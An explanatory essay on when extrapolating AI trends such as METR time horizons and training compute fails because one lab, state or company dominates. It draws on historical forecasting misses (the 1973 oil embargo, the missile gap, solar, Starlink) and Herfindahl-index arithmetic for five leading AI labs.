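# When trend extrapolation fails because one actor gains outsized influence

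## What does extrapolating an AI trend assume about the actors behind it?

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to later dates. Demographers do this with populations, and energy analysts do it with the price of solar panels. AI forecasting relies heavily on extrapolation because several quantities, such as the computing power developers use to train a model, have grown at fairly steady rates for years, and nobody has a theory good enough to replace it.

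A typical trend chart plots a quantity against time, and extrapolating from it ignores the companies and governments whose decisions produced the data. This does little harm while many of them push in different directions and no single decision moves the trend very far. It may do more harm if one laboratory, state or AI system comes to hold much of the capability behind the trend. Whether extrapolation stays valid then depends on the kind of trend and on what the forecaster assumed about the actors.

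### Fitting and extending a line

The forecaster picks a measure, collects dated values and chooses a scale. Many AI quantities double at roughly regular intervals. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, regular doubling makes a straight line. If H₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time in days, the value after t days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), or equivalently log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

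The forecaster gets the slope 1/d from a least-squares fit, which finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The forecaster then extends the line and adds an interval to show how far off it may be.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides numbers for a small example. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. The end of 2026 falls 402 days after that release. METR also reports three doubling times, which differ in how far back the fit reaches, and each gives its own forecast:

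| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 2.1 | 22 hours |
| From 2023 on | 131 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| From 2024 on | 89 days | 4.5 | about 120 hours |

Moving the starting year changes the forecast more than fivefold. METR's interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a forecast of 30 to 72 hours. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the starting value (170 to 729 minutes) or the chance that the trend isn't a straight line.

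Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a prediction of this kind in January 2026 and revisited it seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the recent pace looked faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In February METR estimated roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 89-day line gives just under 10 hours for that date. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. METR's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that is wide enough to include every line in the table. Cotra also relied on the number of long tasks the model could do. It had solved, at least sometimes, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person over eight hours.

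Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI statistics, compares eight candidates, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The group fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions against later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On most of its measures, several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted about equally well, and the group could not determine a growth rate. METR prefers an exponential for its own data. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences in the early points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

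Even a straight line on a logarithmic chart may hide differences in how hard each gain is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A model's time horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

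### Four kinds of AI curve

Forecasters extend curves for training compute, scaling laws, capability, and adoption or revenue. These curves differ in how individual actors affect the numbers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses on each piece of text) times the number of training tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, an increase of about fourfold a year. A chart of the largest training run to date shows a frontier trend, which tracks only the best result by any actor at each moment.

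World computing capacity is also often called "compute", but it is a different quantity, an aggregate trend that sums over all owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions to it have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If one laboratory bought all the chips its rivals had on order, the world total would not change, but the largest feasible training run would jump.

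Scaling laws contain no dates. They relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to the resources spent on training. The version that a DeepMind team fitted in 2022, while building a model called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A and B are constants. The last two terms are power laws. The team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so that a tenfold increase in parameters divides the middle term by about 2.2 and a tenfold increase in data divides the last by about 1.9.

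A scaling law predicts a model's loss from inputs such as training compute, and the formula has no term for which company trains the model. A forecaster can be badly wrong about how much compute anyone will own in 2028, and the formula will still give the loss for any given amount. Concentration among AI developers matters here only because the formula's constants depend on the training method. If a laboratory finds a better method and keeps it secret, outsiders won't know the constants for that method.

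Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the ECI, a measure of what AI models can do, as working somewhat like an IQ test. A statistical model infers how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many AI models, and an AI model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but equal steps should mean equal gains. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

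METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives the time horizon from a logistic curve. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times sets each task's length, and experts guess the length where those times are missing. METR then runs a model on every task, fits its probability of success against task length, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run by itself. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

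The trend lines for training compute and capability both track the frontier, and they depend on fewer actors than a reader might guess from the crowded charts. Epoch AI's retrospective on ECI covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but keeps only the 17 that set a record. By Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI made ten of the 17, Google and DeepMind five, Anthropic one, and Microsoft with NVIDIA one. Different firms can also hold the compute and capability records. Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about an eighth of Grok 4's, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher.

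Adoption and revenue curves track users, hours of use or money, added up across each firm's customers and, for industry figures, across firms. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for October that near-daily use of AI more than doubled, a figure that describes users as a whole and doesn't show whose products they used. Revenue forecasts commonly start from a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so one large contract in the chosen month can skew the forecast. A single company's revenue may come from millions of customers, but it also depends on prices set by one management.

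### What the forecaster takes for granted

Extrapolating a total usually assumes that many contributors act independently, so that one firm's delay offsets another's early delivery. The number of firms is a poor guide to their independence, because ten firms that copy one firm's investment plans behave much like a single firm. Extrapolation also assumes that each firm's share of the total stays stable. If some firms grow faster than others, the total can follow a steady trend for years while their shares shift, and the old growth rate then reflects a mix of firms that no longer exists.

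Extrapolating a frontier trend depends less on averaging across actors and more on being able to see their results. An outsider can only plot results for models that someone has released and someone else has tested. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate. It also marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Measurement has since become harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the rest of its title, and its evidence covers only public models.

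Extrapolating an AI trend also assumes, less obviously, that competition will continue. Past releases came at the pace they did because laboratories had rivals close behind them. A laboratory without close rivals may invest less, release later, or keep its best model for its own use. Extrapolation also assumes that no single actor can decide the outcome. If one actor can stop the others from training large models, or can slow its own work without being overtaken, the trend depends partly on what that actor wants, and past data may hold little information about that.

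A scaling law assumes almost nothing about the actors behind a trend, only that the training method stays roughly the same. But every forecast of the law's inputs depends on assumptions about what those actors will do.

### Three senses of outsized influence

An actor may have outsized influence because it holds a large share of some quantity, has a long lead, or can decide what others are able to do. Concentration, the degree to which a few actors hold most of a quantity, concerns the first of these. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. But the US share is divided among competing companies, none of which can direct all of it.

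An actor's lead is the time the second-placed actor would need to reach the leader's present position. Bogaart and colleagues report an ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI measured a rise of 15 points a year up to the end of 2025, and at that rate a five-point lead is about four months. A small lab could hold such a lead with a modest share of the world's chips.

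An actor can have the power to decide without having a large share or a lead. A government that licenses chip exports may determine which foreign laboratories can train a model, even if it owns none itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A large share or a lead can add to an actor's power, since a company that controls most of a scarce input can refuse to sell it, but forecasters cannot measure that power by measuring shares and leads alone.

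### How such a forecast goes wrong

A trend may undergo what statisticians call a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, which makes a line fitted to earlier data a misleading guide to later data. A new technique can cause a break without any change in who leads. This probably happened in April 2024, when Epoch AI places a break in ECI, around the rise of models trained to reason at length. A dominant actor's change of plan could also cause a break, and a reader could not tell from the chart alone which cause was responsible.

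In other cases the slope holds up but the interval is too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster could therefore be right about the pace but far too confident about the level at any given date. Concentration can also make an interval too narrow, because an interval based on past variation among many actors does not allow for one actor's large decision.

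A trend may also hold while the forecast of its consequences fails. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark horizons were converted from ECI scores, not measured directly. They also depend heavily on the success rate and the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to report that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Still, METR had told readers to expect a gap in the direction Naam found, because its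 tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and are scored automatically.

Eleven days before Naam's article, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved their forecast the opposite way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They brought forward to 2027 their date for AI researchers that a company would value above the best human team working without AI. They did so because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The two forecasts draw on evidence from different companies, and Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the rest. Outside forecasters have little means of checking this, because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and, according to Naam, it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the published assessment.

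## Have forecasts failed before because one state or company changed course?

Forecasters in other fields have also extended trends that depended on a few powerful actors. Some of their best-known failures concern American energy demand in the 1970s, Soviet missiles around 1960, solar power since about 2000 and satellites since 2019. People often blame each failure on a single state or company. A big decision followed by a missed forecast justifies that blame only if the forecast was roughly on course beforehand and no rival cause, such as bad data or an overcautious forecaster, explains the miss equally well. Only the satellite case comes close to meeting both conditions.

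### The oil embargo and American energy use

For decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with economic output, and forecasters assumed this would continue. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews their predictions for 2000. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo assumed growth of 3.6% a year, which would bring energy use to 201 exajoules in 2000 (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and the country used about 72 of them in 1970). Actual use was about 103 exajoules, just over half the forecast.

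The embargo began on 17 October 1973, while Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria. The Arab members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, stopped selling oil to countries they saw as supporting Israel and cut production. Arab output that November was 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, a loss equal to 7.5% of world production, according to the economist Hamilton's 2011 history of oil shocks. On 1 January 1974 the Persian Gulf producers doubled the price.

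OPEC did not act as one body during the embargo. A cartel restricts its members' output to raise the price, but Iran, a member, increased its output in defiance of the Arab states. OPEC set no formal quotas until 1982, and its members have routinely exceeded them since. Economists still disagree about how much OPEC restrains its members. In *Inscrutable OPEC*, Smith found strong evidence that members cooperate, but also showed that the usual statistical tests can barely distinguish collusion from competition with the data available.

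Saudi Arabia looks more like a single dominant actor. In 1981, according to *The cartel in retreat*, an MIT working paper, the consensus was that the price of oil would keep rising from $34 a barrel. Consumption fell instead, and Saudi Arabia cut its production by three quarters between 1981 and 1985 to support the price. It then gave up and raised production, and the price fell from $27 in 1985 to a low of $12 in 1986. This reversal clearly caused that last drop. But the price had already fallen to $27 while Saudi Arabia was still limiting production, so the consensus would have been wrong anyway.

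The embargo's effect on demand is harder to isolate, but the Suez crisis offers a comparison. When fighting closed the canal in November 1956, the Middle East's output fell by 10.1% of world production, a larger share than in 1973. Other producers filled much of the gap within months, and American energy use began growing again. By 1973 the United States no longer had the spare wells to fill such a gap. Its production had peaked in 1970, and Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* reports that net imports rose from 22% of the country's oil in 1965 to 37% in 1973. The size of the cut therefore mattered less than whether other producers could replace the oil.

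Prices were also under pressure before the war. The dollar had lost value, other commodities had become much more expensive, and American price controls were already causing shortages, with more than 1,000 filling stations closed by June 1973. Some economists conclude that the producers had mainly economic motives. Hamilton replies that economic motives alone would not explain why Arab and non-Arab producers chose differently, and concludes that politics largely determined the timing and size of the cuts. Resources' *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* argues that the embargo itself was a token gesture, because oil companies rerouted supplies, and that the price rise did the damage.

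Forecasters who knew about the producers' decision did only somewhat better than those who didn't, which suggests that the decision explains only part of the forecasting failure. One of the people who made the official forecast revised it in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new policies, and got 172 exajoules. That removed 29 of the 98 exajoules of error. *Room for Improvement*, by Laitner, DeCanio and colleagues, lists 14 forecasts and scenarios published after the embargo, from 1974 to 1977. They average 150.7 exajoules, 43% above the outcome.

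Unforeseen prices do not fully explain the forecasters' errors. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgensen assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their model still overestimated demand, at 168 exajoules. Laitner and colleagues report that five studies from the early 1980s came within about 5% of actual demand, but only by assuming prices that were too high, in some cases by several hundred percent. Both results suggest that the models underestimated how much energy people would learn to save at a given price. Slower economic growth also lowered demand.

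Energy forecasts have also been wrong when no producer had done anything dramatic. Typical forecasts from around 1960 put American energy use in 1970 at 63 exajoules, but it was actually 72. Some later forecasts were accurate partly by luck. *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2005) found average errors of only about 4% for projections 10 to 13 years ahead, but much larger errors in economic growth and energy intensity had cancelled out.

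Someone watching the oil producers could have foreseen the danger, though probably not when it would come. During the 1960s, a planning group at Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in which a few producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia, gained market power. Craig and colleagues credit this work with helping Shell respond faster in 1973. Forecasting American demand required watching consumers instead. In the late 1970s, the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and it correctly predicted slower growth in electricity use. Two national studies from 1979 also expected slower growth, as prices rose and people used energy more efficiently. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, judges that these studies held up very well.

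### The missiles that the Soviet Union didn't build

In autumn 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians soon warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

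By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their figures and were estimating what the Soviets would probably build. Their forecast appears in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department has since published. The table compares it with the September 1961 revision, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Estimate | ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1963 |
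|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Even the last figure for 1961 was too high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviets had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The American estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) found that the Soviets had only ever deployed the first-generation missile on four launchers, all at one site.

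The analysts had no series of past deployments to extend, so their estimate wasn't strictly an extrapolation. They worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, judged how far the planners meant to go, and assumed a steady build-up towards that number. A 1961 memorandum in the U.S. State Department collection traces the estimate to a belief in a "relatively steady" deployment programme.

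The September 1961 estimate attributes the shortfall to a decision Soviet leaders made in about 1958. The first missile worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so they built very few and pressed on with a smaller successor. If this dating is right, the Soviet Union had changed course about two years before the American forecast of February 1960, and the analysts didn't know about it.

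Once they did know, their forecasts improved greatly. The estimate for mid-1963 fell to between 75 and 125, and the count in October 1963 was 105 to 120, excluding about 15 more at the test range. The Soviets had even interrupted construction during 1962, for reasons nobody had predicted. Learning of the embargo had helped the energy forecasters much less. One government decided how many Soviet missiles to deploy, whereas American energy use depended on the decisions of millions of households and firms.

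Poor data allowed the error to last. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence officer, explains in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a review written in 1968, that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests but could not see production or search the vast areas where missiles might be deployed. The analysts therefore refused to treat a lack of evidence for deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed. According to a draft briefing from February 1961, they would have preferred to give no numbers but felt that the threat was too serious to leave them out.

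The agencies' interests may also have influenced their estimates. In one CIA briefing from the period, the Army and Navy put Soviet strength in mid-1961 at 50 missiles, while the Air Force put it at 200. The Air Force stood to gain from a large threat, although the Arms Control Association thinks its motives are hard to establish. Soviet leaders also misled the Americans. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that the Soviets apparently flew the same ten bombers past repeatedly at a 1955 air display, and that American analysts then overestimated bomber production.

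But poor data cannot be the whole explanation, because British intelligence had very similar evidence and made more accurate estimates of the ICBM force, though it did worse on medium-range missiles. The evidence therefore didn't require the American assumption of a large, steady build-up. An analyst could have doubted that assumption in 1960, but proving it wrong would have required photographs of the sites or a source close to the Soviet leadership.

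### Solar power and China

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. The main scenario in the 2010 edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* had the world reaching roughly 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world got there around the start of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had roughly 2,000 gigawatts. For years, new editions showed annual installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept climbing.

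China's government and manufacturers are the obvious actors to credit for solar's growth. Chinese panel makers expanded in the 2000s, largely to supply Germany, where the law guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity. China later became the largest buyer of panels too. The IEA's 2022 report on solar supply chains put China's share above 80% at every main stage of making panels. China had invested more than $50 billion in new factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe.

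Even so, China did not break a trend. At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the total had doubled about every two years over the previous decade. If that trend had continued, seven more doublings would have given about 5,100 gigawatts at the end of 2024. That is too high by a factor of about 2.5, but it is closer than the IEA's figure, which was too low by a factor of about 11.

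The IEA missed largely because its scenarios took account of policies that governments had adopted or announced, and assumed little beyond them. It has always said that its scenarios are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single edition, but a weaker one after a decade of errors in the same direction. Other modellers were cautious too. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2022 that published models had, on average, expected solar costs to fall by 2.6% a year in the 2010s, and none had expected as much as 6%. Costs fell by about 15% a year. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler writes that almost no one foresaw the exponential drop in price.

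China may well be the reason solar growth stayed so fast for so long. It is hard to know what would have happened without China, because Germany, Japan and the United States had started the growth and their own firms might have kept expanding, though more slowly. Costs kept falling while manufacturing became more concentrated in one country. Watching the Chinese government would also have helped a forecaster, because it publicly raised its 2015 solar target several times, from 5 gigawatts to 35 by 2013.

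### Satellites and SpaceX

In 2018, the consultancy Euroconsult forecast that the world would launch an average of about 330 satellites heavier than 50 kilograms a year over the following decade. This was about three times the rate of the previous decade and allowed for several planned constellations, which are networks of many small satellites.

In May 2019 SpaceX launched the first large batch of satellites for Starlink, its own internet network. In 2022 it launched more than 1,700 Starlink satellites, all well above the forecast's weight threshold. That was about five times the number forecast for the whole world. The mass reaching orbit rose from a few hundred tonnes a year before Starlink to more than 1,000 tonnes in 2023, and SpaceX carried about four fifths of the 2023 total.

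There is strong evidence that one company, SpaceX, caused Euroconsult's forecast to fail. The world launched about 2,500 satellites and other spacecraft in 2022, of which all but about 750 were part of SpaceX's Starlink network. Many of those 750 were too small for Euroconsult to include in its count, so the rest of the industry was growing at roughly the expected pace. Bad data didn't cause the error, because satellites are easy to count.

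Cheaper launches are a more serious rival explanation. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017, which greatly reduced its own costs. If falling prices had caused the boom, other companies should have launched far more satellites too, but the price they paid hardly moved. SpaceX listed a Falcon 9 launch at $62 million in 2018 and raised this to $67 million in 2022. It kept most of the savings and used them to launch its own satellites, becoming its own biggest customer. Reuse made Starlink affordable, but the totals jumped because SpaceX decided to use its savings this way.

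SpaceX announced this decision well in advance. In November 2016 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate 4,425 satellites, and the commission agreed in March 2018. Forecasters still had good reasons to doubt the plan. In the 1990s a company called Teledesic planned 840 satellites and launched only one, for testing. Iridium built its network but went bankrupt in 1999, and OneWeb, Starlink's closest rival, went bankrupt in 2020. Unlike these companies, SpaceX owned its rockets. A forecaster who gave its plan even a one-in-four chance would have needed to give a wide range rather than a single average of 330.

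### A control case: transistors

Chipmaking became highly concentrated, apparently without a comparable failure of forecasting. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, now known as Moore's law. In the early 2000s about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. Now only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel make them in volume. All three depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

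Nvidia's largest data-centre chips show how much the answer depends on the measure. TSMC made all four of these.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | 26 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 66 million |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 98 million |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | about 130 million |

Between the V100 and the H100, transistor density doubled about every two and a half years, a little slower than Moore's law. From the H100 to the B200, it rose by only about a third in two years. Transistors per product grew 2.6-fold over the same two years, faster than Moore's law, because Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon and sold them as one chip. Whether the trend appears to have sped up or slowed therefore depends on whether a forecaster tracks transistors per product or density.

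Progress has been slower by other measures. The memory cells built into processors barely shrank between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations. By some industry estimates, the cost per transistor, which mattered most to Moore's original argument, has hardly fallen for more than a decade.

The growing difficulty of improving transistors may explain both the slower pace and the lack of competition. As transistors approached physical limits, each generation needed more expensive factories, and companies that could not pay for them dropped out. Progress can therefore slow even if the remaining companies compete as hard as ever.

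The chip industry has also survived serious delays by its leaders. Intel planned to produce its 10-nanometre chips in volume by about 2016 but didn't until 2019. TSMC overtook it in the meantime, so the best available chips kept improving. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines were more than a decade late, and chipmakers got by with older machines, exposing each layer several times. Both delays would have slowed progress more without an alternative. Today a long delay at TSMC would leave only Samsung and Intel to take over, and neither has recently matched its volume of advanced chips. The earlier delays don't show how much such a delay would affect the trend.

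Moore's law may also have lasted partly because chipmakers and their suppliers used it as a shared schedule. As a comparison case, it makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it usually is, since few trends have had a whole industry working to sustain them.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Four famous failures don't show how often such forecasts fail. They are famous because the forecasts were wrong, and people rarely write retrospectives about dominant companies that did roughly what analysts expected. A single control case doesn't correct for this, particularly when its result depends on the measure used.

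The forecasts of energy use and missiles were too high, and those of solar power and satellites were too low, so the cases don't show that a dominant actor pushes results in a predictable direction. A forecaster who knows only that one actor dominates a trend has reason to widen the range on both sides, but not to move the middle of it.

Failed forecasts can still show that one actor can break a trend. Starlink multiplied the worldwide satellite total within about three years, while the rest of the industry stayed close to its expected path. The cases also suggest that information about an actor is most useful when that actor controls the quantity being forecast. It helped most with missiles and satellites, where one organisation could decide the number, and least with energy, where producers could raise the price but could not decide how consumers would respond.

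Hindsight makes all these decisions look easier to foresee than they were. In 2018, SpaceX's application to the regulator looked much like Teledesic's plan, though it now reads like a warning. To estimate how often a dominant actor makes a forecast fail, a researcher would have to pick trends in which one actor held a large share at some past date, without regard to what happened next, and then score the forecasts made at that date. The sample would have to include companies that announced a change of course and never carried it out.

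## How much does a trend depend on many actors averaging out?

SpaceX could multiply the world's satellite launches because no other operator worked on a similar scale. If a hundred companies had shared the launches equally, one company doubling its own would have raised the total by only 1%. Economists have a formula for how much of this averaging remains when a few firms hold most of a total. Applied to AI, it shows that there are too few leading laboratories for unexpected changes at each to average out, so the steadiness of AI trends must come mostly from something else.

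### From shares to volatility

Suppose each actor i holds a share sᵢ of some total, and the shares add up to 1. Each year the actor grows at the expected rate plus a surprise, εᵢ. The surprise in the total is the sum of the individual surprises, weighted by share:

surprise in the total = s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + s_Nε_N

Volatility here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a surprise, and the variance is its square. When surprises are independent their variances add up, and weighting a surprise by sᵢ multiplies its variance by sᵢ². If every actor has the same volatility σ, the variance of the total is therefore σ² times the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the Herfindahl index, H, so

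volatility of the total = σ√H

With N equal actors, H is N × (1/N)² = 1/N, and the total's volatility is σ/√N. That is 10% of σ with a hundred equal actors, but 45% of σ with five. When the shares are unequal, 1/H is the number of equal actors that would provide the same amount of averaging.

### Large firms and national economies

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that firm sizes are far too unequal to dismiss individual firms as a cause of booms and recessions by assuming that all firms are equal. Many economists had done this using the equal-firm version of the formula above. In an economy of a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12% a year, output would vary by only 0.012% a year. Real economies vary by around 1%, so these economists concluded that the causes had to be shocks to the whole economy.

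American firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the largest firm is about twice as big as the second and three times as big as the third. If the smallest of N firms has size 1, the firm ranked i has size N/i. These sizes add up to about N ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the largest firm's share is about 1/ln N. The squared sizes add up to N² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), and the series in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so √H and the economy's volatility also fall only as 1/ln N.

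Increasing the number of firms from a thousand to a million divides the volatility of output by about 32 if the firms are equal in size, but only by 2 if their sizes follow Zipf's law. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with Zipf-distributed sizes, √H, the square root of the Herfindahl index, was typically 12%, which gives output a volatility of 1.4% a year.

Gabaix called this the granular hypothesis and tested it on the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance, with data from 1951 to 2008. He took each firm's growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average for the 100 firms or for the firm's industry, and multiplied the difference by the firm's sales as a share of GDP. The sum of these results is the "granular residual", an estimate of how much shocks specific to these firms affected the economy. It explains about a third of the variation in growth in GDP per person.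 The figure ranges from 24% to 48%, depending on how many earlier years the regression includes and whether it adjusts for industry.

A ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 illustrates the calculation. The year before, the company's sales equalled about 2.5% of GDP. In the strike year, its sales per employee grew 20.5 percentage points less than its industry's. Multiplying the two figures gives a direct loss of 0.5% of GDP, in a year when growth was three points below its average. But the method can't fully separate a shock to large firms from an economy-wide shock that affects large firms more strongly, and Gabaix describes the results as provisional.

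Comparisons between countries support the idea. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) found that smaller economies have higher Herfindahl indices and more volatile growth, after allowing for income per person. In New Zealand, the dairy company Fonterra accounted for a fifth of all exports, and the country's second-largest dairy producer was 1.3% of Fonterra's size.

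Arata (2020), in *The Role of Granularity in the Variance and Tail Probability*, found a limit to the hypothesis using data on more than a million Japanese firms. Shocks to individual firms contribute to ordinary ups and downs in growth, but they can't account for severe ones. Using Gabaix's estimate of firm volatility, these shocks would make Japan's quarterly growth vary by 0.32%, while the actual figure is about 0.8% by a measure that gives little weight to extreme quarters. Arata estimated a 3.3% chance, approximately, that output would fall by more than 2% in a quarter, but firm-level shocks alone would produce such a fall less than 0.01% of the time. Toyota, the largest firm, had sales equal to only 2.2% of GDP.

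Arata also showed that when firm sizes are very unequal and large shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies, an extreme movement in the total usually comes from an extreme shock to the largest firm. Japan's largest firm is too small for this to matter much, but the largest actors in AI hold far bigger shares.

### Five laboratories

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories had at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. The table gives the estimates in millions of H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). The last column compares them with the medians for the end of 2024 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

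| Laboratory | Median | 90% interval | Share of the five | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 3.0-fold |

The sum of the squared shares, H, is 0.22, so the group provides as much averaging as about 4.5 equal laboratories. Its total is 0.47 times as volatile as a single laboratory. If one laboratory instead had 80% and the other four had 5% each, H would be 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65, and the group would provide only as much averaging as about 1.5 equal laboratories. The total would then be 0.81 times as volatile as a single laboratory, 71% more than with the present shares.

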